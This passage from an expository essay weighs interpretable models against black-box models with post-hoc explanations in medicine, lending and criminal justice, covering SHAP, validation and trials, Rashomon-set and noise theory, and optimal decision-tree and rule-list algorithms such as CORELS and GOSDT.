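Selbæk and Hammer conclude that the evidence leans against Rudin, though they say it doesn't settle the debate. The black box was the most accurate model, and the SHAP explanations carried nearly as much information about the outcome as the GAM did. When they shuffled the values along each SHAP curve, the resulting predictor matched the black box worse than a constant guess, so the method's results depend on what the explanations contain.

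But the predictor built from SHAP is itself an additive model, and it performs slightly worse than the GAM, which anyone could have fitted from the start. Selbæk and Hammer attribute the black box's remaining advantage to interactions between features, which additive curves cannot show. A doctor who keeps the black box for its extra 0.017 of AUC therefore gets an explanation that omits the source of that gain. An EBM might close some of the gap, because its two-feature terms can capture interactions, but Selbæk and Hammer didn't test one.

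The datasets limit the conclusion further. They cover diabetes, heart disease and breast cancer, but also wine quality and spam, and none come from courts or lenders. Selbæk and Hammer dropped a German credit dataset because most of its columns had only two values, which makes it impossible to tell curve-based explanations apart. Their curves also pool explanations from many cases, whereas a patient sees only one. The test also doesn't measure whether a person could understand the explanation, so one that spread its content over forty features could still score well.

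### Explanations as idealised models

Several philosophers accept that explanations are approximate but deny that this makes them useless. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, replies to Rudin that scientists have never insisted on strict truth. They distort on purpose, and the task is to separate helpful idealisations from deceptive ones. For example, physicists treat the molecules of a gas as points that don't attract one another, and still predict its pressure well under ordinary conditions. *Understanding Idealization and Explainable AI* responds similarly to the charge that explanations are mere rationalisations because the method that produces them works nothing like the black box.

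*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) argues that approximate explanations of a black box can be useful in medicine. Human experts often give reasons that don't match how they reached a judgement, and people rely on them anyway. A doctor with an approximate explanation may be able to anticipate how the prediction would change with the patient's data, and the paper cites some experiments in which explanations helped users. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) adds that an interpretable model simplifies the world much as an explanation simplifies a black box.

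The comparison is fair up to a point. Developers can find an interpretable model's errors by testing its predictions against outcomes. An explanation adds a second source of error, because it may misrepresent the black box, and ordinary accuracy tests don't measure this. *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning* adds that a scientific model usually represents something in the world, while this kind of explanation represents another model. Physicists use simplified models of gases because they can't replace real gases with simpler ones. A lender may well be able to replace its black box with a simpler model, and then it has to justify keeping the black box and relying on a simplified explanation.

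Idealisations also help only people who know where they are inaccurate, and a bare list of SHAP values doesn't show this. The organisation can answer many specific questions without an approximation. If a patient asks whether a corrected blood test would change the prediction, the hospital can rerun the model. Bilodeau and colleagues found that repeated queries of this sort can outperform far more elaborate attribution methods once the user has stated exactly what they want to know.

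## The case for relying on testing instead of interpretability

A hospital could also judge a model without explanations, as it judges a drug, by what happens to patients when doctors use it. Many doctors know little about the trials behind the drugs they prescribe, and trust a drug because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it and other experts scrutinise it. *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (Babic, Gerke and colleagues, 2021) argues that doctors could trust medical software on the same basis.

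### Treatments that nobody could explain

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for about 70 years before anyone knew how it worked, and they still aren't sure why lithium steadies mood. Plausible explanations have also misled them. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they thought removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed that it didn't.

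Philosophers who defend testing build an argument on this history. It has four premises:

1. Experts' reasons are valuable mainly because they convey causes. An engineer who explains why a bridge will hold also tells us what would make it fall.
2. In medicine, such causal knowledge is often missing or wrong.
3. A model fitted to records learns associations, and reading the model doesn't turn them into causes.
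4. A less accurate model leaves more patients misdiagnosed or untreated.

If all four premises are true, a hospital that gives up accuracy for readability harms some patients and gets little in return. But the fourth premise is irrelevant wherever an interpretable model is equally accurate, which Rudin says is usually the case for tabular data. The first premise is also too narrow, because a judge who can see that a score ignores the current charge learns something useful, even though that fact isn't a cause of anything.

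The comparison with drugs also makes software seem better tested than it is. New drugs normally have to pass randomised trials. Babic and colleagues report that the FDA has cleared most medical devices that use machine learning through a route that only requires the maker to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, usually without a clinical trial.

### Reliability without transparency

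Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, ask what entitles a doctor to believe a black box, for instance one that calculates chemotherapy doses. Their answer is computational reliabilism, which holds that people may believe a result if the process behind it gives trustworthy results most of the time. They take four signs of reliability from earlier work on computer simulations:

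- Developers have compared the program's answers with known solutions and with experimental data.
- The results don't depend on one questionable modelling assumption.
- Methods of this kind have a record of successes and failures.
- Experts in the field have judged the system sound.

Proponents of relying on testing argue that transparency can't replace evidence from tests. If a post-hoc explanation is supposed to make a black box transparent, we still need a reason to trust the program that produced the explanation, and that program may be just as opaque.

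This is a good objection to post-hoc explanations, but interpretable models don't need them. Durán and Jongsma say little about such models, except to ask whether using them would defeat the purpose of using AI. They are also unsure how far to dispense with transparency. They say reliabilism doesn't require transparency, but later call it necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing reliability.

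A model's good record is evidence of its reliability only under similar conditions. Durán and Jongsma note that IBM's cancer adviser, Watson for Oncology, differed in reliability between a New York cancer centre and a Copenhagen hospital. They also call COMPAS highly accurate, but the results from Broward County don't support that.

Supporters of testing also accept that a reliable prediction doesn't settle what to do. Suppose a model correctly reports that a premature baby has a raised risk of sepsis, a dangerous infection. One doctor gives antibiotics at once, while another waits for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both are putting safety first, and the prediction alone isn't enough to decide between them.

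### Interpretability as a means to other ends

In *Against Interpretability* (2020), Krishnan argues that the "black box problem" is badly posed. "Interpretable" has no precise meaning for algorithms, so nobody can say which technical features would make an algorithm interpretable. People usually want interpretability as a means to something else, such as justifying a decision or avoiding discrimination, and there may be other ways to achieve that. For example, a regulator could compare a lender's refusals and later defaults across racial groups without inspecting the model.

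Testing works well when people can say in advance what they want to check. It works less well for faults that nobody has thought of, or when the rules themselves must be public. Babic and colleagues accept the second exception. To allocate a limited number of dialysis machines, they would use an interpretable model even if it were somewhat less accurate, because patients are owed a fair procedure. For a network that detects irregular heartbeats, they would put accuracy first. They mainly object to requiring explanations of black boxes, which they say give doctors "ersatz understanding", a false impression of knowing how the model works.

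### The comparison with human judgement

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, object that critics hold algorithms to a standard that people don't meet. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, reconstructs the argument from two premises. The first is that opaque algorithms are at least as transparent as human decision-makers, who often decide on a hunch and invent reasons afterwards. The second is that, if this is so, it is a mistake to demand more transparent algorithms, because we already accept human decisions.

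Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, whose psychological research Young (2022) reports, think that people hold algorithms to a higher standard than humans because they wrongly believe they understand how humans decide.

Hill accepts the first premise but rejects the second. Human thinking is opaque, but it is much the same from person to person, and we have long experience of how it goes wrong. Algorithms differ in their data, design and goals, and they change quickly. One might discriminate in a way no human would, and nobody would know to look for it. Hill's reply is persuasive for a new model but becomes less so as evidence about that model accumulates. The original argument also shows, at most, that a black box is no worse than a doctor's hunch. That is no reason to prefer the black box to an equally accurate scorecard that anyone can check.

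### What testing requires

Testing a medical model properly takes several stages. The first, the held-out test described earlier, exposes a model that has merely memorised its training data. It can miss a model that relies on a peculiarity of the hospital's records, because the held-out cases will usually share that peculiarity.

External validation means running the finished model, unchanged, on data from a different source. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) gives an example from cosmology of why this matters. A network could estimate the density of matter in a simulated universe to within about 10% from a single galaxy, but it failed on galaxies from a different set of simulations. Marconi and Cabitza (2025) report that fewer than 4% of machine-learning studies in leading medical informatics journals include external validation.

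A model that predicts well on data from elsewhere may still not help patients, since doctors may ignore it or follow it when it is wrong. Researchers can test whether it helps with a randomised trial, assigning patients or clinics by chance to care with or without the model and comparing deaths, missed diagnoses or other outcomes. *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced* (2023) says that researchers rarely study the effects of models in use, so external validation becomes the final test.

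The same article calls for recurring local validation, in which each hospital repeatedly checks the model on its own patients. The Epic sepsis model shows the danger of skipping these checks. Many American hospitals had adopted it before outside researchers found that it missed most cases. The checks can mislead, though, because doctors act on the predictions. If a model correctly warns that a patient will die without treatment, and treatment then saves the patient, the warning looks like a false alarm in the records.

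### Asthma and pneumonia

The best-known objection to relying on tests comes from a project that Rich Caruana and colleagues described in 2015. Its goal was to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network was the most accurate model, but a readable, rule-based model trained on the same data had learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. Doctors explained that hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which reduced their deaths. The researchers feared that the network had learned the same pattern, so they chose a more transparent model for patients.

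This rule improves a model's score on a held-out test, because the asthmatics in the test data also received intensive care. It would also improve the score in external validation at any hospital that treated asthmatics the same way. The prediction is correct for patients who get the usual care, but it becomes dangerous when a hospital uses it to decide who can do without that care.

Defenders of testing argue that reading the model didn't solve the underlying problem in this case, which was that the researchers had data about one question and wanted to answer another. The doctors recognized the danger because they knew how hospitals treat asthma. Defenders of testing therefore think regulators should approve a model only for the specific decision on which someone has tested it, much as they approve a drug for particular conditions. Here, that would have meant a trial in which the model decided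 who went home.

Such a trial could catch the error, but perhaps only at a high price. Suppose that 10% of pneumonia patients have asthma, that 5% of these die under usual care, and that following the model doubles this to 10%. If the death rate among all patients is 10% under usual care, the model raises it to only 10.5%. The number of patients needed in each arm of the trial is roughly

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) + *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)] / (*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>2</sub>)²

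where *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> are the two death rates, and 7.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. For 10% against 10.5%, that is about 58,000 patients per arm. If the trial ran to the end, the model would kill about 290 asthmatics who would otherwise have lived.

If the investigators compared asthmatics separately, they would need only about 430 asthmatics per arm, which means enrolling about 4,300 patients per arm, and the model would cause about 20 extra deaths. But they would have to think to look at asthmatics, and in the real project a readable model drew attention to them. These figures are invented, and real doctors would probably overrule a model that sent severe asthmatics home, which would save lives but also make the fault harder to detect.

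### X-rays and the machines that took them

In 2018, John Zech and colleagues studied neural networks that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays from several hospitals. The networks could pick up signs of which equipment had produced an image. Although these signs don't show the condition of the patient's lungs, they help prediction because staff often use portable machines for patients too ill to go to the radiology department, who are more likely to have pneumonia.

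External testing revealed a problem in this case, because the networks often performed worse on X-rays from hospitals that had not supplied training data. It might not have done so if those hospitals had used the same machines as the training hospitals for the same sorts of patients.

A poor test result also doesn't identify the fault. In the cosmology example, Doboszewski and Elder note that the network's opacity made it hard to establish why it failed on the other simulations. Explanations therefore have a modest role even if doctors never see them. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, a report on a talk by the computer scientist Marzyeh Ghassemi, explanations should be used to audit and monitor medical AI for flaws and biases.

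The two cases suggest how the methods compare:

| Method | Can catch | Can miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out test | Memorised training cases | Misleading patterns throughout the records | Some of the data |
| External validation | Patterns peculiar to some hospitals | Patterns common to all of them, such as the asthma rule | Access to other hospitals' records |
| Randomised trial | Harm from using the model | Harm to small groups that nobody examines separately | Thousands of patients, some of whom may be harmed |
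| Monitoring | Decline as patients or equipment change | Errors hidden by doctors' responses | Continual checking, and harm before discovery |
| Reading an interpretable model | Implausible rules, before anyone uses them | Rules that look plausible but are wrong | Specialists' time |

### The cost in specialist labour

Doboszewski and Elder accept Rudin's view that interpretable models can often match the accuracy of black boxes, but point out that building them requires people with expert knowledge of the subject. Even if accuracy doesn't suffer, interpretability still takes up specialists' time.

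The Event Horizon Telescope, a worldwide network of radio telescopes, produces data faster than astronomers can analyse them. The black-hole image the collaboration published in 2019 used observations from 2017, and one published in 2025 used observations from 2021. Opaque methods could speed up the analysis.

Doboszewski and Elder would trust such a method if its training data cover a wide range of physical possibilities, and if researchers track its likely biases and first test it on questions that other methods have already answered. On questions beyond those, its results must agree with those of independent methods. They see little need for interpretability when these conditions hold.

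Another example is a search of Hubble telescope images for asteroid trails. Volunteers labelled examples, and a network trained on those labels searched the archive. Scientists then checked the results and confirmed 1,701 of 2,487 possible new trails. Nobody needed to understand the network, because experts could look at each image and reject the network's mistakes.

A court can't check a prediction of rearrest in this way before it detains someone, and if it does detain them, it may never learn whether the prediction was right. Doboszewski and Elder don't extend their conclusion to such cases. They say there are good reasons to prefer interpretable models in sentencing and probation, where people may have a right to know the reasons for a decision about them. The labour also seems less of an obstacle there, since a court system can use one scorecard for many thousands of defendants.

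Hospitals may need to pay for both interpretability and testing. *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable* (Bektaş and Gönen, 2025) argues that medical models should be interpretable by design and also validated on outside data. Doctors reading the pneumonia model's rules could have removed the asthma error before a trial began, and researchers could then have used the trial to look for errors the doctors had missed because they seemed plausible.

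## Why simple models can match complex ones when outcomes are noisy

Post-hoc explanations and testing are most attractive when a black box predicts better than a simple model. Black boxes did not predict better on Broward County's rearrest records or Hoadley's credit data. Rudin and several collaborators have since developed a theory to explain such results. They argue that simple models should be expected to match complex ones whenever the recorded features leave much of the outcome to chance.

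### Many models with nearly the same score

Breiman noticed that very different models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after a 1950 film that gives four conflicting accounts of one murder. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates it on FICO's home-equity records with seven kinds of model, including boosted trees, an eight-layer neural network and an interpretable additive model. A random forest was right 69.7% of the time, and the other six between 72.0% and 73.8%. Each model's score also varied by two or three points from one test sample to another. But scrambling the credit bureau's risk estimate raised the boosted model's loss by 18% and the additive model's by only 1%, so equally good models can differ in how much they rely on the same variable.

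To define the effect exactly, let *F* be a class of models, such as all decision trees with up to five levels. Let *L*(*f*) be the loss of model *f*, here the share of cases it gets wrong, and let *f*\* be the best model in the class. The Rashomon set is

*R*(*F*, *θ*) = { *f* in *F* : *L*(*f*) ≤ *L*(*f*\*) + *θ* }

The analyst chooses the margin *θ*. Setting it to 0.01 admits every model within one percentage point of the best. The Rashomon ratio is the number of models in the Rashomon set divided by the number in the class. The set and the ratio both depend on the class, so a class with only one model has a ratio of 1 even if that model is useless.

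### From many good models to a simple one

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2022), in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models*, argue that a large Rashomon set is likely to contain simple models. Think of each model as a point in a space, where the distance *d*(*f*, *g*) measures how much the predictions of two models differ. The argument compares a complex class *F* with a simple class *G* and makes three assumptions:

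- Nesting: every simple model also belongs to the complex class, so *G* ⊂ *F*. For example, a shallow tree is a deep tree that doesn't use its lower levels.
- Closeness: every complex model has a simple one nearby. For each *f* in *F*, some *g* in *G* has *d*(*f*, *g*) ≤ *δ*.
- Room: the Rashomon set of the complex class contains a whole ball of radius *δ*. That is, for some model *f*<sub>0</sub>, every model in *F* within *δ* of it is in *R*(*F*, *θ*).

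Closeness means that some simple model *g* lies within *δ* of *f*<sub>0</sub>. Nesting means that *g* also belongs to *F*, so *g* is in the ball, which lies entirely within the Rashomon set. The error of *g* is therefore at most *θ* above that of the best complex model. If the Rashomon set has room for several balls that don't overlap, each contains a different simple model, so a larger set guarantees more simple models.

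The argument depends mostly on the closeness assumption, that some simple model is close to the best black box, which is nearly the same as assuming the conclusion. Suppose distance is the share of cases on which two models disagree. Models that disagree on 3% of cases can't differ in accuracy by more than three percentage points, so any simple model that agrees with the best black box on 97% of cases is within three points of its accuracy.

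Rudin, Zhong and colleagues argue that a shallow tree can come close to a boosted model, because any boosted model is equivalent to a single deeper tree and shallow trees approximate deeper ones. But a sum of 100 trees with three levels each could require a single tree with up to 300 levels, so whether a tree with about five levels comes close depends on the data. They report that it often does, and on the FICO records they found a tree with seven leaves (end points) that was right about 72% of the time.

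The proof also doesn't address whether people can understand the simple model. "Simple" means only that the model belongs to the smaller class, which could be trees with 500 leaves. "As accurate" means within *θ*, which may be more accuracy than a hospital or lender is willing to give up.

### What 30% noise does to a gap in accuracy

When the outcome is noisy, a simple model can be further from the best complex one and still be about as accurate. Suppose each case has an underlying label that the features determine, but chance flips a share *ρ* of the labels. Let *L* be a model's error before the flips. Where the model was right, a flip makes it wrong, and where it was wrong, it stays wrong unless a flip rescues it. Its error after the flips is therefore, on average,

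(1 − *L*)*ρ* + *L*(1 − *ρ*) = *ρ* + (1 − 2*ρ*)*L*

If *ρ*, the share of labels flipped, is 30%, no model can be expected to exceed 70% accuracy, even one that predicts every original label correctly. A model that is right on 95% of the original labels is right on 68% after the flips. The flips multiply the gap between the two models by 0.4, reducing it from five percentage points to two.

A two-point gap is also hard to detect. On 1,000 test cases, an accuracy of 70% has a standard error (the typical size of a chance deviation) of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 1000), or about 1.4 points. Testing both models on the same cases helps if they mostly agree. If they disagree on 5% of the cases, the standard error of the gap between them is about 0.7 points, but if they disagree on 20%, it is about 1.4 points, and an analyst would often be unable to tell which model was better.

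One model is still better than the other. A lender with a million test records could measure accuracy to within about 0.05 percentage points, which is precise enough to detect a 2-point gap, and the worse model would make 20,000 more mistakes per million applicants. Collecting more cases makes the estimate of the gap more precise, but reducing the noise that narrowed the gap requires better features.

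### How noise leads analysts to simpler models

*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes four steps that lead a competent analyst to a simpler model.

First, noise raises the variance of the loss. A model that is wrong on a share *L* of cases has a loss variance of *L*(1 − *L*). Randomly flipping 30% of the labels would raise a model's error from 10% to 34%, and its loss variance from 0.09 to 0.22.

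Second, this higher variance makes models generalise worse, meaning that errors on new cases exceed errors on the training data by more. With probability at least 1 − *ε*, the excess for every model in the Rashomon set is at most

2*A*/(3*n*) + √(2*σ*²*A*/*n*), where *A* = ln(|*R*|/*ε*)

Here *n* is the number of training cases, |*R*| is the number of models in the set as measured by true error, and *σ*² is the largest loss variance among them. For a set of 4.9 million models and an *ε* of 1%, *A* is about 20. With 1,000 training cases, raising the variance from 0.09 to 0.22 then raises this limit from about 7 points to 11. With 100,000 cases, the limit is about 1 point even at the higher variance. This step therefore matters much less to an institution with a lot of data, which can fit a complex model with less risk of learning the noise.

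Third, the analyst notices the poor results on held-out data and restricts the class of models. Semenova and colleagues simulated this by flipping labels in four real datasets and choosing the depth of a decision tree by cross-validation, which repeatedly fits a model to part of the data and tests it on the rest. As they added noise, the best depth fell, and so did the best number of trees in boosted models. However, a boosted model can still be unreadable with far fewer trees.

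Fourth, good models make up a larger share of the restricted class. Allowing trees one more level adds many more bad trees than good ones. The researchers proved that this share, called the Rashomon ratio, falls with depth for fully grown trees, assuming that the leaves of good trees are clearly more often right than wrong and that some features are too weak to make a good tree by themselves. In calculations on 19 datasets, the ratio fell as trees got deeper or linear models used more features. But the ratio compares models only with the best in their own class, so the evidence that the best simple model matches a complex one comes from the analyst's held-out results.

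Noise can also enlarge the Rashomon set when the analyst keeps the same model class. Semenova and colleagues flipped up to 25% of the labels in 12 datasets and used an algorithm to list every good tree. On average, the number of good trees rose with the noise. They acknowledge that the link between noise and larger Rashomon sets rests mostly on experiments rather than tight mathematical bounds.

### How much simpler the best model becomes

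A 2024 follow-up by Boner, Chen and colleagues, *Using Noise to Infer Aspects of Simplicity Without Learning*, puts a number on the effect. Programs that fit small models often minimise *L*(*f*) + *λC*(*f*), where *C* measures complexity, such as the number of leaves, and *λ* is the price of each leaf. After random flips, the program is in effect minimising *ρ* + (1 − 2*ρ*)*L*(*f*) + *λC*(*f*). Dropping the constant and dividing by 1 − 2*ρ* gives

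*L*(*f*) + [*λ*/(1 − 2*ρ*)] *C*(*f*)

Noise therefore acts like a larger penalty on complexity. With 30% of labels flipped, the penalty is 2.5 times as large. If *λ* is 0.01, a leaf that previously had to remove one percentage point of error must now remove 2.5 points, measured on the original labels. The best model either stays equally complex or becomes simpler. If enough noise is added to push the original best model well out of the Rashomon set, every model that enters the set is simpler than that original best.

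Boner and colleagues tested the formula on four rearrest datasets and four credit datasets. As they flipped more labels, the best trees had fewer leaves, roughly as predicted, while accuracy on test cases with unflipped labels stayed steady. Trees with 4 to 10 leaves were enough to match the accuracy of black-box models on these eight datasets.

The formula assumes the analyst keeps *λ* fixed. If *λ* is zero, multiplying it by 2.5 changes nothing. For trees fitted without a leaf penalty, Boner and colleagues argue instead that noise makes features more interchangeable. Suppose half the cases are positive, and two features used alone have AUCs of 0.80 and 0.70. Flipping 30% of the labels at random lowers these to about 0.62 and 0.58. More features are then nearly as good as the best one, so there are more ways to build a good tree.

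The formula also requires every label to be equally likely to flip, which is implausible for people. A borrower with a secure job and large savings is more predictable than one in seasonal work. And the formula covers only the share of correct answers, averaged over all possible flips, whereas a lender usually needs accurate probabilities too.

### Noisy and non-noisy problems

Rudin contrasts noisy problems, such as predicting rearrest or loan default, with non-noisy ones, in which the features determine the answer, such as recognizing a chair in a photograph. Rudin argues that researchers overestimated complex methods because many of them worked on images and language, where neural networks made huge gains. Rudin also says that these networks "haven't made a dent" in many noisy problems because they can't. The theory doesn't show that they can't. It gives conditions under which some simple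 model comes close, but a complex model could still be a point or two better. Only comparisons on real data can show how often that happens.

When outcomes have no noise, the argument gives little reason to expect that a simple model will match a complex one. If a complicated function determines every label, the Rashomon set may be tiny and contain no simple model. But noiseless problems don't always need complex models. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the classes are so well separated that almost any method performs well.

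The same reasoning applies to post-hoc explanations that imitate a black box. A fixed black box always gives the same answer to the same inputs, so its outputs contain no noise, and a simple imitation will generally reproduce them less accurately. A simple model of the real outcomes may still predict them as well as the black box does, because much of what the imitation fails to reproduce may never have helped to predict those outcomes.

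Noise alone is not sufficient. If someone flipped 30% of the labels on the chair photographs, a small tree that tested individual pixels still couldn't recognise chairs. The same can happen in a table. Suppose it has ten independent yes-or-no features, each present in half the cases. The label is "yes" if an odd number of them are present, and chance then flips 30% of the labels. No small tree can express this rule, though a person could state it in a sentence. A tree with all 1,024 combinations as its leaves could reach 70% accuracy, while a tree that tests fewer than ten features on every path would do no better than guessing, so the closeness assumption fails.

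The argument therefore holds only when the outcome is hard to predict and the features have a fairly simple link to it. Records used in courts and lending often meet both conditions, partly because people chose columns such as prior offences for their plain connection with the outcome. But this can change if an institution collects different data. If a lender added every bank transaction to its records, default might become easier to predict, but the lender might need a more complex model to benefit.

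### Measuring noise before fitting a model

Rudin, Zhong and colleagues say that people who know only that an outcome is noisy can determine, before seeing any data, that a large Rashomon set and good simple models will exist. They want policymakers to use this as evidence for requiring interpretable models by default in many high-stakes decisions. Semenova and colleagues likewise say that an analyst need only suspect noise, without knowing how much there is.

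The amount of noise matters, not just its presence. If 2% of outcomes are flipped, a five-point gap between models shrinks only to 4.8 points. The formula in Boner and colleagues' work requires the flip rate *ρ* but doesn't provide a way to find it.

The obvious estimate of the noise is the error of the best available model, but that requires fitting models first, and it can't distinguish noise from a pattern that every model has missed. In the example with ten features, an analyst who tried only small trees would see 50% error and might conclude that the labels were pure chance. Close agreement between different methods suggests that little is left to find, but they may all have missed the same pattern.

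Comparing cases with identical features gives an estimate of noise without a predictive model. If chance flips 30% of labels, two such cases will have different labels 42% of the time (2 × 0.3 × 0.7). This works when a dataset has only a few yes-or-no features. The FICO data has 23 features, so exact matches are likely to be too rare or too unrepresentative, and pairing borrowers who are merely similar would count some real differences between them as noise.

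Rudin, Zhong and colleagues recommend fitting black boxes first, then trying to match their accuracy with modern interpretable methods. They advise against relying on older programs because CART rarely produced a tree in the Rashomon set, even when researchers reran it on many subsamples of the data.

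## How accurate small trees, rule lists and scorecards are computed

CART often misses the best small tree because it chooses one split at a time. At each step it picks the split that makes the resulting groups purest, usually measured by the Gini impurity, 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of positive cases in a group. A split can score badly on this measure and still be the first split in the best tree.

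Suppose patients recover if they take exactly one of two drugs, because the drugs cancel each other out. Half the patients take each drug, independently, so half recover. Suppose also that 60% of those who recover are under 60, compared with 40% of those who don't, and that age is otherwise unrelated to the drugs. Splitting on either drug leaves both groups with a 50% recovery rate, so the impurity stays at 0.5. Splitting on age lowers it to 0.48, so CART starts with age. Splitting each age group on one drug then adds nothing, and the two-level tree predicts 60% of outcomes correctly, while a tree that splits on one drug and then the other predicts all of them correctly.

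CART can also find a good tree that is larger than necessary. *Interpretable Machine Learning* shows a 16-leaf CART tree for Monk 2, a classic artificial dataset, beside a 9-leaf tree from GOSDT, a newer program that compares whole trees.

### A price for each leaf

Programs of the newer kind put a price *λ* on each leaf, as in the previous section, and minimise

training error + *λ* × number of leaves

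With *λ* = 0.01, a tree with five leaves and 20% error has a penalized error of 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25. A tree with eight leaves and 18% error has a penalized error of 0.18 + 0.08 = 0.26, so the smaller tree ranks better. The analyst chooses *λ*, and a different choice can reverse the ranking. At *λ* = 0.005, the penalized errors are 0.225 and 0.22, so the larger tree ranks better.

Lin, Zhong and colleagues (2020) point out in *Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees* that finding the optimal tree is NP-hard. No known method solves every such problem quickly, so practical programs depend on ruling out most candidate trees without examining them.

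### Branch and bound for rule lists

CORELS, the program that found the three-rule recidivism list, builds rule lists from a set of candidate conditions, adding one rule at a time. For each partial list, it computes the share of people the rules misclassify, plus *λ* for each rule. This total is a lower bound for every list that begins with those rules, because later rules apply only to people the earlier ones didn't cover and so can't correct their mistakes. If the bound is no lower than the total for the best complete list found so far, CORELS discards the partial list and every list that begins with it.

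In this example, 40 of 100 defendants are arrested again, and *λ* is 0.01, so each rule adds the same penalty as one mistake. The last column gives the penalty for stopping after one rule and predicting the more common outcome for everyone the rule doesn't cover.

| First rule | People covered | Rearrested | Mistakes | Lower bound | Cost if the list stops here |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than three prior offences: yes | 30 | 25 | 5 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
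| Male: no | 70 | 32 | 32 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| Under 30: yes | 50 | 31 | 19 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Aged 18 to 20: yes | 20 | 12 | 8 | 0.09 | 0.37 |

The best complete list so far has an objective value of 0.21. Any list that starts with "male" has a value of at least 0.33, because the 32 mistakes about men would remain even if later rules classified every woman correctly. With ten candidate conditions, this comparison eliminates 3,609 longer lists of up to five rules. Lists that start with "under 30" have a lower bound of 0.20, but another rule would add at least 0.01, so no extension can go below 0.21 either. CORELS then extends only the lists that start with prior offences or with ages 18 to 20.

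Two further checks account for much of CORELS's speed on real data. When people have identical features but different outcomes, some mistakes are unavoidable whatever rules come later, so CORELS adds those mistakes to the lower bound. When two partial lists contain the same conditions in a different order, it keeps only the better order. Angelino and colleagues switched off each check in turn. Without the check for identical people, runs on the Broward County records that had taken about a minute were still unfinished after more than two hours, and the researchers stopped them after they had used about 250 gigabytes of memory. The noise that limits every model's accuracy can therefore also make it easier to prove that a list is the best available.

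On data covering 6,907 people and 122 candidate conditions, CORELS examined 28 million partial lists in about 36 seconds. Angelino and colleagues calculate that checking every list of up to five rules would have taken nine hours, and every list of up to ten rules 21 million years. CORELS typically found the best list within about a second and spent the rest of the time proving that no other list was better. Angelino and colleagues estimate that the same search would have taken 13.5 days on a computer from 1984, the year CART appeared.

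The time depends heavily on *λ*. Angelino and colleagues also predicted whether New York police would find a weapon on someone they stopped and searched, using 29,595 records and 46 candidate conditions:

| *λ* | Rules in the best list | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 2 | 0.6 seconds |
| 0.01 | 3 | 70 seconds |
| 0.0025 | 6 to 10 | 27 minutes |

A smaller penalty per rule allows longer lists, and there are far more long lists than short ones. *Computing the Collection of Good Models for Rule Lists* (2022) reports that, in the worst case, the number of partial lists grows exponentially with the permitted length.

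The proof shows only that no list built from the candidate conditions has a lower objective value on the training data. For the Broward records, the researchers divided age into five bands, with narrower bands for young people than ProPublica had used. A different division might have allowed a better list.

### Dynamic programming for trees

Trees are harder to search than rule lists because both sides of every split can branch again. In *Optimal Sparse Decision Trees*, Hu, Rudin and Seltzer (2019) presented what they call the first practical algorithm for finding optimal trees from yes-or-no features. Its successor, GOSDT, is faster because it uses dynamic programming, solving each smaller problem once and reusing the answer.

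Let *V*(*S*) be the lowest cost of any tree for a group of cases *S*, out of *n* cases in all. Then

*V*(*S*) = min { *λ* + *m*(*S*)/*n*, min<sub>*j*</sub> [ *V*(*S* with *j*) + *V*(*S* without *j*) ] }

Here *m*(*S*) is the number of cases in *S* with the less common outcome, which the tree misclassifies if it stops there. The alternative is to split *S* on some feature *j* and add the lowest costs of the two resulting groups.

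The best tree for a group of cases doesn't depend on which questions produced the group. Asking about age and then sex isolates the same young men as asking about sex and then age. GOSDT therefore stores each solution by the set of cases it applies to. An earlier program, DL8.5, stores solutions by the questions that led to the group, so it may solve the same problem several times.

GOSDT also keeps a lower and an upper bound on the loss of each group, and tightens them as it runs. Suppose the two groups produced by splitting on age have losses of at least 0.12 and 0.10, or 0.22 in total, and GOSDT has already found that splitting on prior offences gives a total loss of at most 0.20. Then age can't be the best first question, and GOSDT can drop it without computing the exact loss of either age group.

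*MurTree* (Demirović, Lukina and Hebrard, 2020) introduced an algorithm of the same name that limits the number of splits and has a special fast routine for the last two levels of a tree. The paper reports that the algorithm handles tens of thousands of cases and runs several orders of magnitude faster than earlier methods. A more recent overview, *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026), also says that MurTree's dynamic programming cut run times significantly.

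The number of features is usually a bigger obstacle than the number of cases. In 2021, *Interpretable Machine Learning* put the practical limit for a run of about ten minutes at thousands of cases and tens of yes-or-no features. In the worst case, an exact search for a tree with *d* levels and *k* features to choose from has to solve on the order of (2*k*)<sup>*d*</sup> problems, which is 320 billion for five levels and 100 features.

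### Guessing from a black box

Fitting a boosted model first can shorten the search. *Fast Sparse Decision Tree Optimization via Reference Ensembles* (2021) uses such a model to add three guesses to GOSDT. The first is that the tree needs only the cut-offs that the boosted trees used, such as an income of £30,000, so the program considers no others. The second is how deep the tree needs to be. The third is that a small tree will misclassify the cases that the boosted model misclassifies. This third guess raises the lower bounds, so the program can discard more candidates.

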